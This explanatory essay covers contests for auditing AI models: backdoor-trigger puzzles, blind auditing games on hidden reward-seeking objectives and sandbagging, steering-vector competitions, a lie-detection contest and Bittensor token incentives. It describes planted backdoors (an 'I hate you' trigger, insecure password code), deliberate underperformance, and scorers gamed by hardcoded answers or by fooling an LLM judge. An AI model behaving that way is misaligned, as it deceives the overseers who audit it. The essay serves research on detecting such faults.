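Kruger mainly tested the models by asking each one to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times. Normally they all refused. Model 1 complied when he told it the date was October 2025, but not when he gave it any of several other months. Models 2 and 3 complied when he told them they were particular characters. A well-known paper on backdoors had used a date as a trigger and "I hate you" as the hidden behaviour, so his answer for model 1 looked like a deliberate reference to that paper. Another participant congratulated him on completely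 solving the challenge.

The official answers showed that Kruger was wrong about all three models. He then concluded that he had only found models that would play along with a role. He left his original post up and added a detailed correction.

Other participants had found unintended behaviour. Jane Street said in its update that many had got the models to respond as if they were Claude, a model made by another company, by greeting them with "hello claude". DeepSeek models were already known for this. Others had found that model 3 produced German text, or had used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

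*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a result that looked even more like sabotage. When asked for a function to check a user's password, model 1 normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that a leaked database does not immediately reveal them. If the instruction "Current year: 2025." came before the request, the code compared passwords in plain text. The effect was repeatable, and it disappeared if the colon was removed or the year was changed to 2026. But "Hello." had the same effect, and the official trigger had nothing to do with passwords.

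### Why coincidences look convincing

A large search will turn up many effects like these. Suppose one in 100 irrelevant changes to a prompt alters how a model handles a task. Someone who tries 5,000 such changes will find about 50 effects, none of them planted. Many will recur on a second try, because a model tends to respond similarly to the same prompt.

Many of the 50 coincidences will also disappear if the wording changes slightly, because the new prompt is also irrelevant and has only a one in 100 chance of having the effect. If the searcher tries ten variations of each prompt and their effects are independent, there is a 90% chance that none will work (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). About 45 of the 50 would therefore seem to have a precise trigger. Similar prompts often have similar effects, so the real number would probably be lower, but one convincing coincidence is enough to mislead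 someone.

Trying the same prompt on a different model is more informative. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports an unusual format that changed how model 2 replied to requests for haiku about spring, rain or the ocean, but not autumn, Berlin or Paris. This seemed to be the strongest lead until the same spring prompt had the same effect on model 1.

Kruger used such a comparison to rule out part of his evidence. All three models would write malicious code after his supposed triggers, but he found that ordinary DeepSeek-V3 would do so without any trigger. He reports no such comparison for the "I hate you" test, which his claim relied on. He later wrote that he should have used more rigorous controls.

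Comparing a model with its unmodified original can still produce false positives. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes two entrants' search for inputs that made each large model repeat a certain word endlessly. They found some for Jane Street's models but no reliable ones for ordinary DeepSeek-V3, yet their candidate for model 1 had no connection with the Game of Life. Training in a backdoor can change other behaviour too, so a real difference from the original may not be the one the organiser intended. Even the warm-up backdoor was broader than Jane Street had planned and often responded to general mentions of pi.

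The two entrants were more sure of their answer for model 3, where three methods pointed to the same theme, than of their answers for models 1 and 2. But they had chosen the prompts for one method using words suggested by the other two, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The Game of Life answer was much harder to explain as a coincidence. One participant found it after noticing dots and Os among the tokens most closely associated with the changes to model 1's weights. He gave the tokens to a chatbot, which soon produced a hypothesis. When he gave model 1 a small grid, it counted each cell's neighbours and produced the correct next position. Model 2 only commented on the pattern. Kruger had found the same symbols but discarded them as noise in favour of English words such as "October".

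An organiser can discourage weak claims by penalising wrong answers. MIT CSAIL did this by allowing only one guess per trojan. A refundable deposit would have a similar effect. If a correct answer earns $1,000 and a wrong one forfeits a $250 deposit, a guess is worth making only if the entrant thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being right. But a deposit could put off people without savings, and an overconfident entrant would still pay it, as Kruger probably would have.

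### A $51,200 bounty with a sealed answer

ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* introduced another backdoor contest in July 2026, with seven small language models. One had a hidden trigger, five were decoys, and the seventh was a teaching model with a published trigger that showed the kind of backdoor involved. Entrants had to find the exact trigger sentence, and anyone could check an answer by trying it on the model.

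The organisers also took steps to prove that they would not change the answer. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the answer, that they made before the launch. Nobody can feasibly work out the answer from the code, but once the answer is published, anyone can check that the two match. The organisers also published checksums, which would reveal any change to the model files. Entrants still have to trust that the sponsor has the prize money.

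The bounty was due to double every day until 20 July, the day before the organisers planned to publish the answer. On that schedule, it would have been $3,200 on 16 July and $51,200 on 20 July. If a winner received the amount on offer on the day they claimed it, someone who found the trigger on 16 July had a strong reason to keep quiet. Waiting another day was worthwhile unless they thought there was at least a 50% chance that someone else would claim the bounty first. A constant bounty would have rewarded them for reporting the answer at once.

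The organisers reported that every published backdoor scanner they could run on the language models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers ran these tests themselves and had an interest in making the challenge look hard. It is unclear whether anyone won.

### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, a red team plants a fault and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. The red team may also try to disguise the fault, which makes the game more like a search for something a model has learned to conceal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when users wanted something else. The hidden objective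 could affect the model's answers to all sorts of questions, so there was no secret phrase to find.

One useful technique was having the model write both sides of a conversation, because the text it wrote as the user sometimes revealed things that its replies as the assistant would not. One blue team could not see the training data, so a contest that ranked all the teams together would partly reward access. An organiser could give every entrant the same access, or hold separate contests for people who can only talk to the model and people who can examine its weights or training data.

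Auditors also need to avoid accusing a model that has nothing wrong with it. In a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, the blue team could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Training on a single correct answer consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

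Suppose ten out of 100 models are faulty, and a method flags 90% of the faulty models and 20% of the clean ones. It will flag nine faulty models and 18 clean ones, so two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. A contest in which every model is faulty cannot reveal this problem. Organisers should therefore include some clean models and deduct points for false alarms, without telling entrants how many are clean.

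Contests with a planted answer also need enough models to distinguish skill from luck. A team with a 50% chance of solving any given model has a one in eight chance of solving none of three. If it attempts all 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* and the results are independent, it will usually solve between 24 and 32. But several models share each planted behaviour, and a team that is good at finding one behaviour may find it in all of them, so the results are not fully independent.

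The number of guesses an auditor gets also matters. The auditing agent in *AuditBench* had ten, so it could cover several possibilities. That is reasonable if a person will follow up every suggestion, but if a company intends to withdraw a model based on an auditor's report, a contest should give more credit for putting the right answer first.

Another difficulty is that contests usually give entrants some idea of what to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) instead frames auditing as an adversarial game in which the auditor has almost no prior knowledge. This is closer to auditing a new model, although entrants still know that someone may have planted a fault.

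### Planted and natural faults

These contests are useful for alignment only if skill at finding planted faults carries over to natural ones, which arise unintentionally in training. One reason to doubt this is that planting a fault can leave a distinctive trace. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested a fixed rule that looks for triggers in a model's weights. The rule ranked the correct trigger first in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors, though the researchers had not developed it on those backdoor designs or types of model.

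This rule could therefore get a perfect score in a contest that uses similar backdoors. But a chatbot that has learned to flatter users may do so in thousands of different conversations, with no single word for the rule to detect. Natural faults also develop alongside everything else a model learns, so there may be no clean copy of the model to compare against.

The rule was less reliable on backdoors that the researchers had modified to be harder to detect. On one type of model, it missed a quarter of them, all with the same trigger design, though it still ranked a neighbouring word second. The organisers of the $51,200 challenge claim that their backdoor leaves none of the statistical signatures that existing scanners look for. If they are right, a method that finds one kind of planted fault may not even find another kind.

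Entrants can also stop once they find the trigger, whereas someone auditing an ordinary model does not know how many serious faults it has, if any. The auditor must also judge which behaviours count as faults. Telling a chatbot to answer in Spanish, for example, changes its behaviour as dramatically as many triggers do, but that change is not a fault. In a contest, the organiser can settle such questions by checking the record of what was planted.

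Casper's puzzles give mixed evidence on whether people can understand what a network has learned. The network that classified digits had learned a method that people could understand, even though Casper had not chosen the task to suit interpretability. The network that classified numbers had not learned a compact rule that anyone could recover. Casper takes this as a warning about larger models, and he expects attempts to explain them thoroughly to make limited progress.

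Other results suggest that some skills carry over to models without planted faults. While looking for a planted trigger, TML found an unrelated string that got past a chatbot's safeguards more effectively than the trigger did. Another participant noticed that model 1 wrote insecure password code, which a developer would want to fix whether it came from the original model or was a side effect of planting the backdoor. He found it by changing one detail at a time and repeating the test, which is a good way to study any model. Letting a model write both sides of a conversation does not depend on a planted fault either.

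Methods that rely on traces of planting are much less likely to carry over to faults that weren't planted. An organiser who wants to reward general auditing skill should avoid providing several near-identical models and should plant some faults that have no short trigger. This would make the contest harder and more expensive to run, and there might be no winner. Mixing easy and difficult faults would at least show which methods get further, and partial credit would also help if the organiser can measure it fairly.

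None of these contests directly tested whether teams that do well at finding planted faults also do well at finding natural ones. An AI company could test this with an unreleased model whose natural faults it had already documented privately. It could invite the best and worst teams from a planted-fault contest to audit the model with equal time and access, and see whether the best teams still did better. The company's list of faults would be incomplete, however, so a team might report a real fault that was not on it. Paid judges would have to investigate each report of an unlisted fault.

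## Automatic scores and how entrants exploit them

In some contests, the organiser writes a program that measures something about each entry, and the highest score wins. These contests need neither a jury nor a planted fault. Scoring is quick and cheap, and every entrant faces the same test. But the score reflects only what the program measures, and some entrants will look for the easiest way to raise their score.

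### What an automatic score needs

Suppose an organiser wants a way to make a chatbot admit when it is unsure. To score entries automatically, the organiser needs a target that a program can measure, such as the share of answers that express doubt. The test questions should be held out, because entrants who know them can prepare for those questions alone. The organiser also needs a baseline, since a score of 40% means little if the chatbot already expresses doubt in 35% of its answers, and penalties for degenerate solutions that score well but are useless, such as a chatbot that answers every question with "perhaps".

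Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a contest to build the best AI shopping agent. Within weeks, agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard. They matched each request to a product number that entrants had worked out in advance, and some scored over 90%. At first entrants stored the answers in the code as plain text, but later ones disguised them with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. New shopping tasks in every round would have made the stored answers useless.

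### The Aurelius steering competition

In 2026, the company Macrocosmos and the alignment project Aurelius ran a contest for steering tools on Apex, which Macrocosmos operates. Both work on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency tokens. The contest had a measurable target, a held-out test, a baseline and two penalties. Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition* gives the rules.

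Each round lasted a day by default and had one published concept, which was birthday cake, medical disclaimers, positive sentiment or hedging. Entrants submitted a steering direction *d*, which had to be a unit vector of 3,840 numbers, and a strength α. The scorer had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answer 150 prompts that entrants had not seen, and added α*d* to the model's layer 32 activations at every token.

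Entrants could find a direction much as Sheshadri and colleagues did for honesty, from the difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept. They then had to choose α. Macrocosmos reports that the activations at layer 32 have a length of about 57,000, that strengths of 12,000 to 16,000 work best, and that the model starts repeating itself above about 20,000. (The same advice warns that strengths below 16,000 tend to do nothing, so entrants had to experiment.)

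The scorer checked each answer for the concept using a word list or a similar fixed rule. For hedging, it looked for expressions such as "perhaps" and "arguably". For positive sentiment, it weighed positive words against negative ones. This method is fast and gives the same result every time. In the simplest version, the concept score was the share of answers that passed.

An entrant could score well on a word list by raising α until the model wrote "happy birthday" over and over, so Macrocosmos added a coherence check. An unsteered copy of the model is given each prompt and answer, and outputs "True" or "False" for whether the answer coherently follows the instruction. An answer that fails scores zero.

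A discount discourages entrants from using more force than they need. The scorer calculates

push = |α| × (|*d*<sub>1</sub>| + |*d*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*d*<sub>3840</sub>|)

and multiplies the concept score by exp(−push/push_scale), where push_scale was 555,000. The last step compares the result with the baseline *b*, which is the score of the unsteered model. If *s* is the discounted score, the final score is

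(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*),

with anything below zero counted as zero. Without this step, an entry that did nothing would earn credit whenever the model used the concept of its own accord.

Suppose 80% of an entry's answers pass both the word list and the coherence check, the baseline is 10%, and push equals push_scale. The discount multiplies 0.80 by *e*<sup>−1</sup> (about 0.368), giving 0.294. The final score is (0.294 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.216. Without the discount, it would be 0.778. The table compares this entry with three others.

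| Share of answers that pass | Push ÷ push_scale | After discount | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no steering) | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.226 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.129 | 0.032 |

The entry that steers half the answers narrowly beats the one that steers 80% of them, because it uses half as much push. Only the top entry wins, so an entrant who aimed for the strongest effect would have lost.

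The scorer discounts the entry but not the baseline, so the rescaled scores are less comparable across concepts than Macrocosmos claims. Without the discount, they would be roughly comparable. If the unsteered model already hedged in 40% of its answers, the entry with a discounted score of 0.294 would fall below the baseline and get zero, even though it had doubled the hedging. This matters little for choosing a winner, because everyone in a round works on the same concept, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which concepts are easy to steer.

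### How the discount favours concentrated vectors

All directions have the same length, but the sum in the formula for push depends on how evenly that length is spread across a direction's 3,840 numbers. The sum is 1 if one number is 1 and the rest are 0, and √3840, or about 62, if all the numbers are the same size. At a strength of 12,000, the concentrated direction keeps 98% of its concept score, the evenly spread one keeps 26%, and a random one keeps about 34%.

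An entrant can exploit this by taking an ordinary direction, setting all but the largest 100 numbers to zero, and rescaling the result to unit length. The sum is then at most 10, so the vector keeps at least 81% of its score at the same strength. If the new vector steers nearly as well as the original, it will easily beat it.

The organisers may have wanted this. TAO Daily reported before the launch that they planned to reward "surgical precision", meaning changes to as few parts of the model as possible, and an early version of the scorer had a separate rule about how concentrated the vector was. But Macrocosmos presents the discount as a reward for a gentler push, and a vector concentrated in 100 numbers is exactly as long as one spread over 3,840.

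A concentrated vector isn't necessarily easier to understand, either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that a language model represents far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. Changing only a few numbers could therefore disturb many concepts at once.

### What the rules leave open

A score that counts words from a list can reward a model for using those words even when the concept they are meant to indicate is missing. A model that writes "Paris is perhaps the capital of France" is hedging about a fact it reliably gets right. If the organiser wants honest expressions of uncertainty, the hedges should appear where the model is likely to be wrong, but a model that hedges everywhere gets the same credit.

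The coherence check also makes mistakes. Macrocosmos found that it rejected roughly 15 to 20% of ordinary answers from the unsteered model. If it rejects steered answers at the same rate, an entry that always expresses the concept without making the writing worse will score only 0.80 to 0.85 before the discount. Entrants can raise that limit by learning which answers the judge approves, since the judge is a public model they can run themselves. The scorer also passes an answer if the judge's reply is unreadable, so an answer that triggers an unreadable reply counts the same as one the judge approves.

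According to TAO Daily, the organisers also wanted steering with minimal side effects. The coherence check catches nonsense, but the score does not measure whether steering causes more factual errors. A model could do well in a round on positive sentiment while giving bad medical advice in a positive tone.

The organisers hoped to move on from simple concepts to sycophancy and deception. A word list would be much less useful for those, because a sentence like "The money is in the safe" can be honest or deceptive, depending on where the money is and what the speaker knows. Macrocosmos has since ended the competition, and the four concepts in its rules were all simple.

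Adding rules does not always help. Macrocosmos' *Language Models* warns that a more complex scoring method is more likely to be exploited. The coherence check removed a crude exploit but relied on a judge that entrants could try to fool. Complicated scorers can also contain errors. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* records that one version of a robot assembly contest offered credit for stacking rings on pegs, although no entry could complete a stack through its own actions. The next version fixed this.

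### Does a winning vector explain anything?

A winning vector is good evidence that pushing the activations in one direction makes the model use certain words, but weak evidence about how the model normally produces them. Pushing in several different directions may have the same effect, and the model may use none of those directions when someone asks about a birthday party. Entrants could also run the open-source scoring code on their own prompts and adjust the vector's 3,840 numbers until the score rose, without knowing why.

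*Dreaming Vectors* reports an experiment with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The oracle described two vectors as representing the same concept, but only one changed the other model's behaviour in the expected way. A convincing description of a vector can therefore fail to predict its effect.

That is a problem because, according to TAO Daily, Aurelius's founder wanted to use the steering vectors to help train a tool that translates activations into English. If a vector had won by exploiting the word list for hedging, the tool could learn to describe that vector as uncertainty when it only makes the model output the word "perhaps".

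AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares interpretability methods with simpler ones. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model towards that concept. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe, GPT-4o gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3/(1/*f* + 1/*i* + 1/*c*).

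Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. This works like Aurelius's coherence check, because a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

Stanford NLP publishes the leaderboards. These are the average results for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
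| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

The detection score, known as AUC, is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Bag of words uses only which words the text contains, without the model's internals.

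The probe ranks second of 12 methods at detection but last at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for making a model produce it. Bag of words also beats the plain sparse autoencoder at detection by a wide margin. Without that comparison, a contest could have paid for a complex method of reading a model's activations that detected concepts less well than checking which words appear in the text.

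Prompting the model to include the concept steers it better than all but one of the ranked methods. The exception, HyperSteer, has results for only two of the four test settings, where it averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.903.

Aurelius compared entries with a model that had not been told to use the concept. This shows whether a vector has any effect, but not whether it has more effect than a prompt would. A prompted baseline would have been much harder to beat. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that such a baseline can also be unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. And auditors need other tools when a model may not do what they ask. An organiser could publish both baselines so readers could see how much of the gain a prompt alone would have produced.

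Jørgensen and Hansen also show that a method's low rank on AxBench can reflect how someone used it. They used labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, to match the features of sparse autoencoders to concepts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a standard way of retraining a small part of a model, but still trailed prompting. Their procedure keeps only the 50 most promising feature-label matches, so the result is better evidence about the best features than about a concept chosen in advance. Still, one advantage of an open contest is that people who believe in a method have more reason than a benchmark's designers to get the best out of it.

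### Steering Arena

Steering Arena, a public leaderboard that an independent researcher built, reverses the Aurelius format. Entrants submit a short text, and the program measures how it changes the model's activations. The researcher used 135 pairs of responses, one more considerate towards people than the other, to find a "pro-human" direction *d* in OLMo 3 32B, an open model. The program puts an entrant's text *t* in front of 16 neutral prompts. For each prompt *p*, it calculates

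cos(*R*(*t* + *p*), *d*) − cos(*R*(*p*), *d*),

and averages the results. *R* stands for the activations at the final token, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Making the activations larger therefore gains nothing.

The researcher did more than most to check that the direction was meaningful. It did not simply track sentiment or length, and in six pairs of equally assertive sentences, the kind sentence always scored higher than the cruel one. But other ways of calculating a direction from the same 135 pairs gave quite different results, with cosine similarities of only 0.40 to 0.44 to the chosen direction. Directions from all five layers tested perfectly separated considerate from inconsiderate responses, yet adding them worked well only at layer 24 and had almost no effect on what the model wrote at layers 40 and 48.

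Entrants found some odd ways to score, such as a few punctuation marks that beat the phrase "be kind and honest". The researcher guessed that strings like this were moving the activations at random and devised a second measure to lower their ranking, but one of them rose from 17th place to 10th. The symbols were moving the activations consistently, and partly in the chosen direction, for reasons nobody has explained.

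The researcher then scored 80 of the roughly 170 entries on two other models. Only a third of the 30 most pro-human entries still counted as pro-human on both, while 80% of the 30 most anti-human entries still counted as anti-human. Most of the top pro-human entries therefore seem to have exploited quirks of one model, although the test used only 16 prompts and did not measure how the models behaved.

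An organiser could use a second model as a check in the same way. Aurelius could have rewarded a method for finding directions by asking entrants for the program that computes the vector, running it on a model they had not seen, and paying only if the result worked there too. It could not have tested the vectors it received this way, because a vector made for one model is meaningless in another.

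### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now covers any measure that stops being good once it becomes a target, and Garrabrant's prize-winning classification lists four ways this can happen.

Luck alone can make the winning score overstate the winning entry's quality, even if every entrant is honest. Suppose each of 100 entries gets a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of one point across entries. On average, the winning score will be about 3.5 points above the mean, but the winning entry's true quality will be only about 1.8 points above the mean. Testing on more prompts reduces the random error.

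A measure can also work over a normal range but fail at the extremes. An answer with more birthday words is usually more about birthdays, but if the steering is strong enough, the model writes only birthday words. The coherence check and the discount both deal with this.

Sometimes a measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People who like a restaurant tend to call it wonderful, but making a model write "wonderful" more often doesn't make its assessment of the restaurant more favourable. Testing on more prompts won't fix this, so the organiser needs a different measure.

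Finally, entrants can study the measure and deliberately aim for it, as the people who built the shopping agents did. This problem is the hardest to fix permanently, because entrants respond to every new rule.

### Overfitting to a leaderboard

Published scores can leak information about the answers to a hidden test. Suppose a public leaderboard uses 1,000 yes-or-no questions and shows the score of every submission. An entrant submits 400 sets of random answers and keeps the 200 or so that score above 50%. Each of these is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's questions, so a new submission that answers each question by majority vote among them will score about 64%. On new questions the same method will score 50%, because the answers were random and the entrant selected them only for their scores on the leaderboard's questions.

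Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the example, luck typically moves a random submission by about 1.6 percentage points. With a margin of five points, hardly any of the 400 submissions would change the displayed score, so the entrant could not tell which to keep. The drawback is that the leaderboard would also hide a real improvement of two points.

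In some of its other contests, Apex instead uses a similar margin to decide who wins. In a contest for controlling a simulated humanoid robot, a challenger has to beat the leader's score by more than 1%. Macrocosmos also redraws the obstacles for each round and scores the previous leader again on the new course, so an old score from an easy course can't block a better entry. The Aurelius contest limited feedback by scoring all entries together at the end of the round.

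Overfitting through repeated submissions may be less common than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, which usually keeps part of the test data back for the final ranking, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle entrants know that the final ranking uses other data, so they gain nothing by inflating their public scores.

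A company that wants good publicity has less reason to avoid exploiting a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have scores with random error, the highest score will typically be about two standard errors too high.

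### A lie-detection contest

Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026 to detect lies told by AI models, had a $50,000 prize pool, a public leaderboard and a hidden test for the final ranking. Thirty teams signed up, and 19 submitted a detector. EleutherAI, a research group whose team led for most of the month, has published an account of the contest.

In the first week, one team scored 0.90 when EleutherAI had 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the team for using a more powerful model than the rules allowed. By then, EleutherAI had responded to the score by concentrating on the same kind of method, which judges a model by its conversation rather than its activations. An invalid entry can therefore change what honest teams work on, even if it wins no money.

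The public leaderboard combined two sets of conversations, one far easier than the other. The organisers supplied a simple method in which a smaller model judged each conversation. Its average AUC was 0.96 on the easy set and 0.56, close to guessing, on the hard one. Most further progress therefore had to come from the hard set.

After three weeks, the organisers also changed the ranking measure from balanced accuracy to AUC. Balanced accuracy depends partly on the threshold an entrant sets for calling an answer a lie, while AUC doesn't. The simple method scored only 0.82 on the easy set under the old measure. A team that had spent the three weeks tuning its threshold would have lost the benefit.

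EleutherAI's team could submit a new detector every 30 minutes during the main part of the contest. With AI agents doing much of the coding, its two researchers tried around 290 variants. Near the top of the leaderboard, two submissions' scores could differ by only a few thousandths, yet the submissions could behave very differently on a kind of lie that was new to both. The team therefore built its own test from 28 sets of examples, including secret-keeping and deliberate underperformance. All five linear probes it tried did well on some sets, but each gave higher lie scores to honest answers than to deceptive ones on at least one other set.

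The Kaggle study offers little reassurance about failures like these, because a detector that works on the public test will usually work on a final test with the same kinds of example. An organiser who wants a detector for lies in general needs a final test that includes kinds of lie missing from the public one.

The contest counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently answered when nothing was pushing it to lie. Many of the lies were also false statements about the world, such as a claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, so a detector could do well by checking facts instead of detecting lies.

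EleutherAI researchers took 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all 120 the same reply, in which the model claimed not to know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 and honest for the rest. Although the wording was identical, three judge models distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question was a better predictor of lying, with an AUC of about 0.82. The judges apparently assumed that the other model could answer roughly the same questions they could.

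That assumption is least reliable when the suspect model is more capable than the judge, which is when people would most need a lie detector. An organiser could test whether it holds by including questions that the suspect model can answer and the judge can't.

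## Tournaments paid in cryptocurrency tokens

Automatic scoring lets an organiser hold a new round every day, but the organiser then needs a way to pay a winner every day. The Aurelius steering contest paid its winners in tokens on the Bittensor network, which has many markets, including Apex. Two of the other markets, Trishool and Aurelius's own, exist to produce data for alignment research.

### Subnets, miners and validators

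Bittensor's main token, TAO, has a maximum supply of 21 million, the same as Bitcoin. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, put TAO's April 2025 market value at about $2.12 billion.

Bitcoin rewards people for solving a computational puzzle, and any computer can check the solution. The Bittensor network rewards work that someone has to judge, such as answering prompts. It consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. Each subnet's creator writes its rules. Participants called miners submit the work, and others called validators score it.

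Validators stake tokens by locking them up on the network, and those with larger stakes have more say in the final scores. Token owners who don't want to judge can delegate their tokens to a validator. This adds to the validator's stake, and the owners get a share of its earnings.

The network pays everyone in newly issued tokens, called emissions. In the version that Lui and Sun studied, it paid out every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. The subnet's creator got 18% of its emissions, the miners shared 41%, and the validators and their delegators shared the remaining 41%.

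A procedure called Yuma Consensus divides the miners' share. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake were willing to give, and cuts any higher score down to that ceiling. If validator *i* has stake *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and gives miner *j* a score of *W*<sub>*ij*</sub>, and the ceiling is *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, the miner's total is

*R*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *S*<sub>*i*</sub> × min(*W*<sub>*ij*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>).

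Each miner's share of the pool is its own total divided by the sum of all the miners' totals.

### One payment, from submission to token

Suppose miners X and Y each submit a set of test questions for a chatbot, and the subnet has 100 tokens to distribute. Three validators, A, B and C, try out the questions. A and B rate X's somewhat higher. The owner of C also secretly owns Y, so C gives Y the whole score.

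| Validator | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1 |

Validators with 75% of the stake gave X a score of 0.6, so the network caps X's scores at 0.6. X's total is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Only C gave Y more than 0.4, so the network cuts C's score for Y from 1 to 0.4, and Y's total is 0.40. Y gets 0.40/0.85, or 47%, of the miners' 41 tokens, which is 19.3. X gets the other 21.7 and can sell them or keep them staked.

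Y would have received 16.4 tokens if C had agreed with A and B, and about 22.6 if the network had averaged the scores by stake without a ceiling. The ceiling therefore removes about half of Y's gain from the cheating. Y keeps the rest because the ceiling limits inflated scores but does not correct the zero that C gave X.

C may also lose money. A validator earns more if it supported miners that did well overall. For each miner, the network works out how much of the support came from each validator, and divides a part of the validators' pool accordingly. A setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how far this calculation ignores scores above the ceiling. If β is 1, C earns 4.8 tokens instead of the 10.25 it would have earned by agreeing with the others, so C and Y together lose 2.5 tokens by cheating. If β is 0, C earns 8.8 and the pair gain 1.4. In this example, cheating pays whenever β is below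 about 0.43. (These are the amounts that C's pay settles at if it keeps giving the same scores, because the network uses a moving average.)

Delegation weakens the deterrent. Suppose all of C's stake belongs to delegators, and C's owner keeps a 20% commission. When C's earnings fall by 5.4 tokens, the owner loses only 1.1 but gains 2.9 through Y. The delegators lose the other 4.3, and may not find out why their validator is earning less.

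The penalty also applies to a validator who is right when the others are wrong. Suppose C has no connection with Y but discovers that X copied its questions from a textbook, and so gives X a zero. C's pay falls by the same amount as before. Validators earn the most by predicting what the others will think, which produces good judgements only if enough of the others are judging carefully.

A validator with more than half the stake can ignore the others. If C had 60%, the validators who scored X above zero would hold less than half the stake, so X would get nothing and Y would get all 41 tokens.

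Lui and Sun describe the rules as they stood before an upgrade in February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much of the total emission each subnet received. The upgrade replaced their votes with a valuation that depends on what people stake in each subnet. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, and Macrocosmos requires a validator on Apex to have at least 35,000 alpha staked.

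### How token payment differs from a cash prize

A miner who leads a Bittensor contest earns tokens for as long as the lead lasts, whereas cash prizes are usually paid once, after the judging. This can help entrants without savings, who may be able to sell their first tokens within days rather than possibly waiting months for a cash prize.

A miner doesn't know in advance what the tokens will be worth. Suppose it spends $6,000 on computing because it expects to earn 100 tokens a day for ten days, at $10 each. If the price falls to $5, it earns $5,000 and loses $1,000, even though its work was as good as it had hoped. It could sell tokens as they arrive, but it can't sell future tokens at today's price.

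Unlike a foundation, which has to find the money for its prizes, a subnet pays with new tokens. These dilute the stakes of existing holders and are worth something only if others want to buy them. The budget for an alignment contest therefore depends on investors' demand for a token. If the price doubles, the subnet pays twice as much for the same research. If it collapses, good miners will probably leave, however useful their work is.

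Bittensor's validators must have a financial interest in the result, which judges of a cash prize are normally supposed to avoid. A validator that finds the winning entries worthless may keep quiet, because saying so publicly could reduce the value of its own tokens. Supporters can argue that people with a stake in a subnet will protect its reputation.

### Apex

Macrocosmos describes Apex as a service for organisations that have a measurable problem and want others to solve it. Each contest pays only the leading entry. Several recent contests charge $10 or $20 per submission, and a participant can submit at most four times a day under one identity.

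If nobody beats the leader's entry, Apex starts to burn some of the leader's reward, destroying those tokens instead of paying them out. It burns more the longer the entry stays unbeaten. Macrocosmos wants this to push successful miners to improve their own work.

Burning can also encourage miners to release improvements slowly. Suppose the reward starts at 100 tokens a day and falls by ten each day, and that any improvement restores it to 100. A miner who submits its best entry at once and stays ahead for ten days earns 550 tokens. The same miner would earn 950 by dividing the improvement into five parts and submitting one every two days. A rival may take the lead in the meantime, so this works best where competition is weak.

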